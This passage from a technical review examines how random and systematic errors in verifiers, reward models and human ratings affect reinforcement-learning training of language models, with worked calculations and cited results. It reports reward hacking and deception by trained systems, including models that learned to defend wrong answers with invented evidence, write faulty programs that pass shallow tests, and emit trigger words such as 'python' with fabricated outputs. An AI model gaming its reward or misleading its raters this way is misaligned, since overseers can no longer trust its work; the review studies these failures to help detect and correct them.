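| Llama-3.2-1B | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row, but some of the gain may come from larger updates rather than from removing the effect of errors. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained without errors. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean already cancels the false-positive rate, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

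El Mansouri and colleagues also estimated the error rates of existing reward models on a sample of answers known to be right or wrong, then used those rates to correct the models' rewards. One reward model rejected 39% of correct maths answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. Correcting for these errors raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

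Small differences in their results may be due to chance. In one comparison, using standard GRPO and one of the reward models, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the correction alone and 79.1% with the correction and the new divisor. GRPO cancels the correction when it is used without the new divisor, so the first two results should differ only by chance. They differ by 3.7 points, so chance could also explain the 2.6-point gain from using the correction and the new divisor together.

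### Does error change the speed or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether random errors only slow training or also change its final result. They considered a single problem, on which the model gives a bad answer with probability p. The model's score z determines p through the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Good answers earn J more than bad ones on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ. The update lowers z in proportion to p(1 − p)J/σ, where the factor p(1 − p) reflects that training needs both good and bad answers to compare. Lowering z then reduces p by a further factor of p(1 − p), because the sigmoid is flat at both ends. Together, these steps give

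rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so bad answers become rarer until they disappear if J is positive, and become more common until they replace the good ones if J is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. This assumes the model sometimes gives a good answer to begin with, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

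J sets the training speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. That estimate holds when half the answers are bad, but the slowdown gets worse as the model improves. With 30% false positives and 20% false negatives, the formula gives about a third of the error-free speed when 10% of answers are bad, and an eighth when 1% are. Without errors, σ shrinks as the rewards become nearly uniform, which magnifies the few remaining differences, but false negatives keep σ large, so those differences are magnified less.

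Random errors can also change the outcome if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues derive this result, as do El Mansouri and colleagues.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without such a penalty. They had the model attempt each problem eight times and randomly flipped unit-test verdicts. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

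| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. But accuracy collapsed much faster at −0.1 than one would expect from such a small value. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers contributed, because the software gave them no reward even if they were correct, which lowered J further. The experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the error-free one, since all of them stopped after 1,410 updates.

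False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, as the formula predicts for a weak model. If the model solves a problem only 13% of the time, false positives affect far more attempts than false negatives do, so they raise σ more. Learning on that problem starts more than twice as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives.

### Errors on single attempts and on whole groups

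J doesn't capture how errors cluster. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests and 16 attempts per problem. They flipped test results in four ways: one result at a time, all results for one attempt, one test's results for all 16 attempts, or every result for all 16 attempts. The table shows the highest share of tests the models passed on 90 other problems when 10% of results were flipped. J is 0.8 in all four cases.

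| What the researchers flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Every result for the group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test, for all attempts | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests, for one attempt | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Single results | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Flipping the rewards of a whole group lowered scores by about a point or less, while flipping individual rewards within a group lowered them by three to five points. Most of the noisy results come from only one or two runs, but GRPO's formula suggests a reason for the difference. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage, so with 10% noise the correct signal still outweighs the reversed one by nine to one. If all 16 attempts in a group are correct, flipping the whole group does no harm, because the rewards are still equal and every advantage is zero. But if the verifier independently misjudges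 each attempt 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that it rejects at least one of the 16, and training then pushes the model away from a correct answer.

Plesner and colleagues' main results, which gave the paper its title, come from whole-group flips, the easier case. Qwen3 8B's score, averaged over two fixed points late in training, stayed within 1 percentage point of its noise-free result at up to 20% noise and was about 2 points lower at 30%. Its best score fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 at 50%.

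The small losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and this interval covers only variation between runs on the same 90 problems. The model also improved from 49% to 60% at 50% noise, where J is zero. The researchers added no noise to the penalty for answers without a code block, so some of the improvement at every noise level may have come from learning the format.

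People usually misjudge one attempt at a time, so flips within a group are probably a better guide to human error than the headline figure of 20%. Tolerance also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model lost less than 4 points on maths problems when the rewards for 40% of questions were wrong, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem. Wrong answers that stay in the answer key do more harm at high rates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found little loss in most settings when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. At 50%, however, none of the improved algorithms in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) beat plain GRPO.

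### How often are human preferences wrong?

Preferences have no answer key, so the usual evidence about error is how often raters agree. OpenAI reported that the people who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently and equally often, then by the agreement equation their accuracy is 84%, which gives a J of 0.68. Anthropic found only about 63% agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who compared responses for its HH-RLHF dataset, which implies an accuracy of about 75% under the same assumptions.

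*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates for five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags those the prediction gives good reason to doubt.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
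| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures are shares of suspicious labels, and Pan and colleagues don't report having human readers check them. A model that can't predict a preference will disagree with about half the labels even if all are right. This may explain the 48% figure for SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes. If 48% of its labels were actually wrong, they would be little better than random.

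The estimate for HH-RLHF may also be too high because of how the labels were prepared. The training set has 160,800 comparisons, and Pan and colleagues count exactly twice as many samples, which suggests that they labelled each response separately as good or bad. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would be labelled "bad", and Cleanlab could flag that label as an error even though the rater had chosen correctly.

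### Training on flipped preferences

Randomly flipped preference labels shrink the score gap a reward model learns between two responses, but they don't change which response scores higher as long as raters are right more than half the time. Suppose people truly prefer response A with probability 0.95, but 20% of the recorded choices are flipped. A then wins 77% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted difference in score falls from 2.9 to 1.2. The greater danger is that a large model trained on limited data memorises individual errors.

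One remedy is to build the error rate into the loss. If the reward model gives A a probability of P and raters record the wrong choice with probability f, the chance of a recorded choice for A is

(1 − f)P + f(1 − P).

Training penalises the negative logarithm of this number instead of −log P. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.1% and the rater picks B. The ordinary penalty is 6.9, but with an f of 10% it is 2.3, so a single surprising choice has less influence. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of correction by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so f is 5%.

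Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning and drops the labels that fit worst, up to the estimated error rate. After the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.089 on clean test data. Building the error rate into the loss reduced it to 0.083, and SelectiveRM reduced it to 0.057. Language models trained with SelectiveRM's rewards also gave safe responses slightly more often, for example 74.5% of the time instead of 72.7% on one set of harmful requests. Because the flips were random, these results are weaker evidence about errors that follow a pattern.

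*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to represent the randomness in people's choices. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. If response A is equally likely to lead response B by 3 points or to trail by 1, its average lead is 1 point. From that average, the ordinary formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Averaging the predictions for the two cases gives a more cautious 61%.

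### Error and real disagreement

All these corrections assume that a right answer exists, but people may want different things. If everyone prefers short answers but ticks the wrong box 40% of the time, short answers win 60% of comparisons and two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time. Both figures are the same if 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. We can't tell the cases apart from one vote per person, however many people vote.

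Asking the same people the same questions again can help distinguish careless answers from settled preferences. People who tick boxes carelessly will repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time, while those with a settled preference will always repeat it. Repeating questions requires more ratings, and people may remember their earlier answers, so it helps to wait before asking again or to disguise the repetition.

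This distinction determines whether the correction is valid. With an error rate of 40% in both directions, J is 0.2, and the corrected support for short answers is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 100%. This recovers what the raters want if they were careless, but if they really disagree, it ignores the preferences of 40% of people. SelectiveRM carries a similar risk, because a minority's consistent preferences can look like errors when most labels for similar responses are the opposite.

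## When does faulty feedback teach the wrong behaviour?

Faulty feedback teaches the wrong behaviour when an agent's choices affect which feedback is wrong. Such errors are systematic, meaning they depend on the task or on what the agent did. Unlike a random error, a systematic error gives the same wrong reward every time the agent repeats the behaviour that triggers it.

Suppose a robot cleans properly on 990 nights out of 1,000 and sweeps the dirt under the rug on the other ten. The user only glances at the floor and approves if no dirt is visible. Proper cleaning leaves visible dirt on 20% of nights, so the user rejects 198 nights and wrongly approves the ten when the dirt is under the rug. The false-positive rate is at first 10 out of 208, or 4.8%. J is 0.95, and random errors at that rate would barely slow training. But hiding the dirt always earns a reward and proper cleaning does so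 only 80% of the time, so training makes hiding more common until the robot does it every night. The false-positive rate is then 100%, although the user judges the floor as before.

### Corrupted rewards in theory

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In another, taken from a real experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game scored well by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

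Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no agent can guarantee a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible agent. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings may be right, or the true rewards may be the other way round. The robot behaves the same way in both cases because its observations are identical. If it spends a fraction x of 100 steps in the shower, it loses 100(1 − x) in the first case and 100x in the second. The larger loss is at least 50, which is half of the 100 that the worst policy loses.

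Any better guarantee needs an assumption about where the errors are. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors, and that at most q other states are corrupt. These assumptions aren't enough for an ordinary agent, because it observes a state's reward only while it is there, so it has no other reading to check a corrupt one against. Even an agent that allows for corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can lose nearly as much as possible.

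The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. The agent can work out every true reward if it can observe each one from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, at most one report is wrong, so three are enough because the other two agree. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet this condition if a supervisor evaluates the robot's work back in the laboratory.

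However, the proof applies to faults that depend on where the agent receives the report. A user who doesn't know about the dirt under the rug will give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote will also produce that answer.

Without such reports, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt and 32 have an observed reward of at least 0.968, the agent has at most a 1-in-32 chance of choosing the corrupt one, so its expected true reward is at least about 0.94. This works only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones, and the guarantee can be much weaker when the agent can't stay in one state.

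### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect verifier to see how they affected the language models trained with it. The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Some versions of the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, while others accepted any answer close to the right one or any response containing a certain word. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after up to 500 training steps.

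| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
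| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends up at a similar level, although OLMo with random false negatives was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls.

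Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid triggering them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo evaded the language detector by adding repetitive words. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier instead rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model can't avoid the false negatives and learns nothing from those questions.

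False positives have the opposite effect, because training makes the answers that trigger them more common. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages in GRPO were zero and learning stalled. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found that false positives were more harmful than false negatives, in agents rewarded by models that interpret images.

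Both trigger words guaranteed a reward, but they led to different behaviour. The models trained on "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the sum step by step, mostly correctly. Those trained on "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. In one example, the model, which could not run code, gave −33.0534 for the sum above; the correct answer is 79.637. Once every attempt contained "python", all attempts earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured a correct answer.

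Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the attempts that contain the trigger. If one of four attempts is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong attempt's is −0.58. A trigger that appears in the correct attempt and one wrong attempt then has a conditional advantage of 0.58, and one that appears only in wrong attempts has −0.58.

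They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word trigger. Four of them illustrate the results.

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two triggers were about equally common at the start, so they caused similar initial error rates, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also appeared with wrong answers, but it was rare enough that training on correct answers eliminated it before it could spread.

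In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These were artificial faults in a simple task. The same patterns appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, but a real verifier may have several faults that interact.

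### Wrong answers in the training data

The same trigger can help one model and harm another. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) also rewarded every response that contained "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at maths. Before training, the model already wrote Python in 65% of its solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It couldn't run the code either, but 61% of those solutions were correct, compared with 28% of the others. For this model, "python" therefore had a positive conditional advantage.

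Shao and colleagues took questions on which a model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from such rewards or got worse.

Much of the improvement seems to come from habits the model already had. Making it begin each response by proposing to use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions were newer than the model, the false and uninformative rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorised answers.

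Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed it, coin-toss rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

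In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the result for wrong answers. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had missed equivalent answers in a different format. In a fuller check, they used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers and removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems.

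After this cleaning, a model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but the two papers' measurements differ less than their conclusions. The gap on MATH-500 between training on right and wrong answers was 5 points in the first paper and 9 in the second. Mislabelled data also can't explain the gains from coin-toss rewards, which used no labels.

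Training can tolerate so many random flips because a correct attempt is still more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one on every question. If the verifier flips 30% of its verdicts at random, for example, J is 0.4 on every question. If instead 30% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, J may be high on average, but it is zero or negative on those questions. Each time one of them comes up, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and may accept wrong ones.

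Whether J is zero or negative depends on which answers the model gives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label inactive if the model never gives that answer. All the model's attempts then get zero reward, and it learns nothing from the question. An active wrong label matches an answer the model does give, so training reinforces the mistake. Zhu and Kang's labels were active because they came from the model's own errors, and the model earned about two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct labels.

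Skills learned on correctly labelled questions also carry over to mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on both rose together early in training, before accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind. This may be why Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answers, the model ended up worse than before training. This doesn't fit the account above, because such labels should be mostly inactive. Perhaps the few accidental matches caused the decline, since a single rewarded attempt in a group of 16 gets a very large advantage.

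Human errors can be as harmful as a model's. Zhu and Kang found faults in 372 (62%) of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. A method that corrects rewards for known error rates didn't reliably help, probably because it assumes that errors are random.

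### Properties that nobody checks

Neglecting a property also causes systematic error. If no rater checks whether a program protects passwords, two programs that differ only in this respect get the same score and therefore the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the secure one. More ratings don't help, because all the raters overlook the same property.

Failing to check a property does more harm when the property takes effort to achieve. Suppose a robot has eight hours a night, needs half an hour per room and earns one point for each clean room. Locking the windows also takes half an hour, and nobody checks them. A robot that locks the windows earns 15 points and one that doesn't earns 16, so training teaches it to leave them unlocked, even though every room was scored correctly.

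### Over-optimising a reward model

Reward models make errors of their own, and agents trained against them learn to exploit those errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Because human ratings are expensive, the study replaced human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The researchers used comparisons labelled by this model to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the true reward changed.

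The proxy's score kept rising, but the true reward rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's responses have moved from those it gave at the start. When the model writes n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the true reward follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With reinforcement learning it follows R = d(α − β log d). Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for illustration. In the first formula, the true reward is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to 0.8 at d = 4. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

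Random error alone can't produce such a peak. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of true reward on average. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy's score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to features that stop being reliable as the model's responses change. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit.

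Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the true reward that training could reach. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early, and didn't give more true reward for the same d. In a later theory of such training, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 22%, provided that K is large enough. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

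Online training, in which raters keep comparing new responses, corrects only the errors that raters can see. In both of these studies the judge was right by definition, so the results can't show what happens when raters are wrong.

### Raters who can be misled

Training on human ratings can produce work that only looks right. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The raters judged the video accurately, but they couldn't tell from it whether the hand had grasped the ball.

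Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

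The models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had trained them to deceive, but persuasive mistakes had earned more reward than obvious ones. A reward model trained on more ratings of this kind would predict the raters' approval more accurately, including their approval of wrong answers. Giving raters more time or better tools could help, but would make each rating more expensive.

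### Do rubrics fill the gaps?

A rubric lists the aspects of a good response so a judge can score each separately. For a medical question, the list might include the right diagnosis, a safe dose and advice on when to go to hospital. The reward is usually a weighted average of the scores. Once "safe dose" is on the list, two answers that differ only in the dose no longer get the same reward.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on rubric scores with models trained on a single overall rating from a judge model. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain may be the better measure of correctness, because HealthBench is also graded with rubrics.

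Rubrics have gaps too. If a rubric for a program doesn't mention passwords, the secure and insecure versions still get the same score. Averaging can also hide a serious failure. With five equally weighted items, an answer that recommends a fatal dose but does everything else well scores 80%, while a safe answer that is curt and badly organised fails two items and scores 60%. Giving no reward to answers that recommend an unsafe dose would prevent this, but someone has to know in advance which items are that important.

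The judge can also make systematic errors on individual items. If it accepts any mention of a hospital as adequate advice, a model can learn to add the same sentence to every answer, even when the patient has a mild cold. Egashira and colleagues cite evidence that a single word or symbol can fool a language-model judge, and they list rubric-based rewards among the settings where researchers still need to test for plateaus and collapses. Scoring each item separately makes this kind of failure easier to spot. If nearly every response passes the hospital item after a few hundred training steps, a doctor can read twenty of them to check whether the advice fits the patient.

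## How can a few careful judgements correct many cheap ones?

Amodei and colleagues suggested combining infrequent evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. Survey statisticians already had a way to do this for measuring average performance.

Suppose the user of the cleaning robot gives a quick score out of ten to each of 10,000 nights. On another 100 nights, chosen at random, the user gives a quick score and then a careful one after a three-hour inspection. The quick scores average 7.0, but on the inspected nights the careful score is on average 0.5 lower than the quick one. The robot's true average is then about 7.0 − 0.5 = 6.5. In general,

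estimate = average cheap score + average of (careful score − cheap score) on the random sample.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended this method from averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. A machine-learning model supplies the less careful scores, and the method needs no assumption about why those scores are wrong.

The standard error of the estimate is

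√(variance of the differences / careful scores + variance of the cheap scores / cheap scores).

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the combined estimate is √(0.16/100 + 1/10,000), or about 0.04. The 100 inspections alone would give a standard error of 0.10, and matching the combined estimate would take almost 600 inspections. The quick scores alone would give a standard error of only 0.01, but their average would be half a point too high.

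A standard deviation of 0.4 for the differences requires a correlation of 0.92 between quick and careful scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the differences vary as much as the scores themselves, and the method gains nothing. A version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore multiplies the quick scores by an adjustable weight. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is about one half, and 100 inspections give as precise an estimate as about 133 would without the quick scores.

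Choosing the weight from only a few careful scores can make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, cheap scores help only if their correlation with the careful ones is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of careful scores. The minimum correlation is 0.33 for 11 careful scores and 0.10 for 102.

### How much a weak judge can save

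When a judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of careful labels needed by at most half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for right-or-wrong verdicts and unbiased corrections based on a random sample.

Suppose the robot succeeds on 90% of nights. A judge who rejects every failure and one in nine of the successes is also right 90% of the time, and makes 100 careful ratings as informative as 180. A judge who approves every night's work is right just as often but adds no information. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with such verdicts, the savings in careful ratings exceeded the limit only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit doesn't apply to tasks where checking the work is much easier than doing it.

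Without correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions and are scored by how often they agree with the judge. Each model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Better models then disagree with the judge more often, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### Why the sample must be random and recent

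The correction works only if the inspected nights resemble the rest. If the user inspects only on weekdays and the robot moves the rug at weekends, the inspections miss the nights when the quick score is most wrong.

The user can still inspect suspicious nights more often, as long as every night has a known chance of inspection above zero. The user then weights each difference by the inverse of that chance. If the user hears strange noises on 100 nights out of 10,000, they might inspect 50 of those nights and 50 of the other 9,900, choosing at random within each group. They would multiply a difference on a noisy night by 2 and a difference on a quiet night by 198.

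The user also has to draw a new sample as the policy changes. Suppose the robot hides dirt on 1% of nights and the quick score is five points too high on those nights, so the average correction is −0.05. If training raises the share of such nights to 50%, the correction should be −2.5, and a user who keeps the old one will overrate the robot by 2.45 points on average.

Such changes can be fast. In one experiment, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model directly on the scores of a critic, a network that estimates whether an answer is correct. Within 100 steps, the average score exceeded the true success rate by 0.70, up from 0.19, and accuracy on new problems had fallen by 17 points.

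In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analysed the same problem in reward models. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the original model's responses may not give the best reward model for later responses. New comparisons would fix this but are expensive, so they reweighted the old ones by how much more likely the current model is to produce those responses than the original was. If both responses in a pair have become ten times as likely, the comparison counts 100 times as much.

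In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, this beat standard RLHF without new labels. It can't make up for behaviour missing from the old data, though. If the robot used to hide dirt on 1% of nights, there is a 37% chance that 100 old inspections include no such night.

### What random audits can detect

Careful reviews of random episodes can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. If a fault occurs in 1% of episodes, reviewers need about 300 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing it, since the chance of missing it in 299 reviews is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. They need about 3,000 reviews if the fault occurs once in 1,000 episodes, and about 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000. At three hours per review, 30,000 reviews would take 90,000 hours. If 300 reviews find nothing, the fault rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 faults in a million episodes.

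Rare, severe faults can also make an estimate look far more precise than it is. Suppose that on one night in 10,000 the robot leaves the front door unlocked, which the quick score misses and a careful inspection counts as a loss of 1,000 points. This lowers the true average by 0.1, but there is a 99% chance that none of 100 inspections will include such a night. The user calculates the standard error from those same inspections, so it will usually still come out at about 0.04, when the true standard error is about 1.

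An alarm can reduce the number of careful reviews needed to find a rare fault. Suppose the fault occurs in 0.1% of episodes, and the alarm goes off in 2% of episodes, including 90% of those with the fault. Then 4.5% of the episodes that set off the alarm have the fault, and reviewing 65 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the faulty episodes that the alarm misses differ in kind from those it catches, a 95% chance of finding one of them would take about 29,000 random reviews of episodes that didn't set off the alarm.

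All these figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault. If they notice it half the time, they need twice as many reviews, and if they never notice it, no number of reviews is enough. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, give the example of subtle security holes in software, which are extremely expensive to label correctly. Developers can test reviewers by planting faults. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted security holes, they probably notice roughly 60% of similar ones, but the test doesn't show how often they notice kinds of hole that nobody thought to plant.

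### Correcting individual ratings

Correcting the average doesn't change what an agent learns from a method like GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean reward. An average correction can help developers choose between policies or decide when to stop training. But a correction has to differ between attempts to improve the training signal.

A correction also has to match the judge's actual errors. A developer who suspects that a judge favours long answers might deduct points for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this makes the results worse if longer answers really are better. On prompts with seven answers each, taking GPT-4's ranking as the truth, the method found 58% of the top two answers without the length adjustment and 52% with it.

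*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few careful labels to learn where the cheap ones are wrong. Each label marks a response as good or bad. CleanRM estimates a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each response, whereas many earlier corrections assume the same rates for all responses. For example, raters will rarely approve a reply that books a meeting at the wrong time, but they may disagree about whether practical advice is better than sympathy.

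First, a small network estimates the two error rates for each response, and the program corrects the label with the same formula as for a verifier with known error rates. It then matches the corrected labels with the careful ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. Two responses mismatch more if their labels differ or their meanings are less similar. Training adjusts the estimated rates to reduce the total mismatch.

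The reward model then trains on the cheap labels, with a loss that corrects for the estimated error rates. If those rates are right, this loss equals, on average, the loss correct labels would give.

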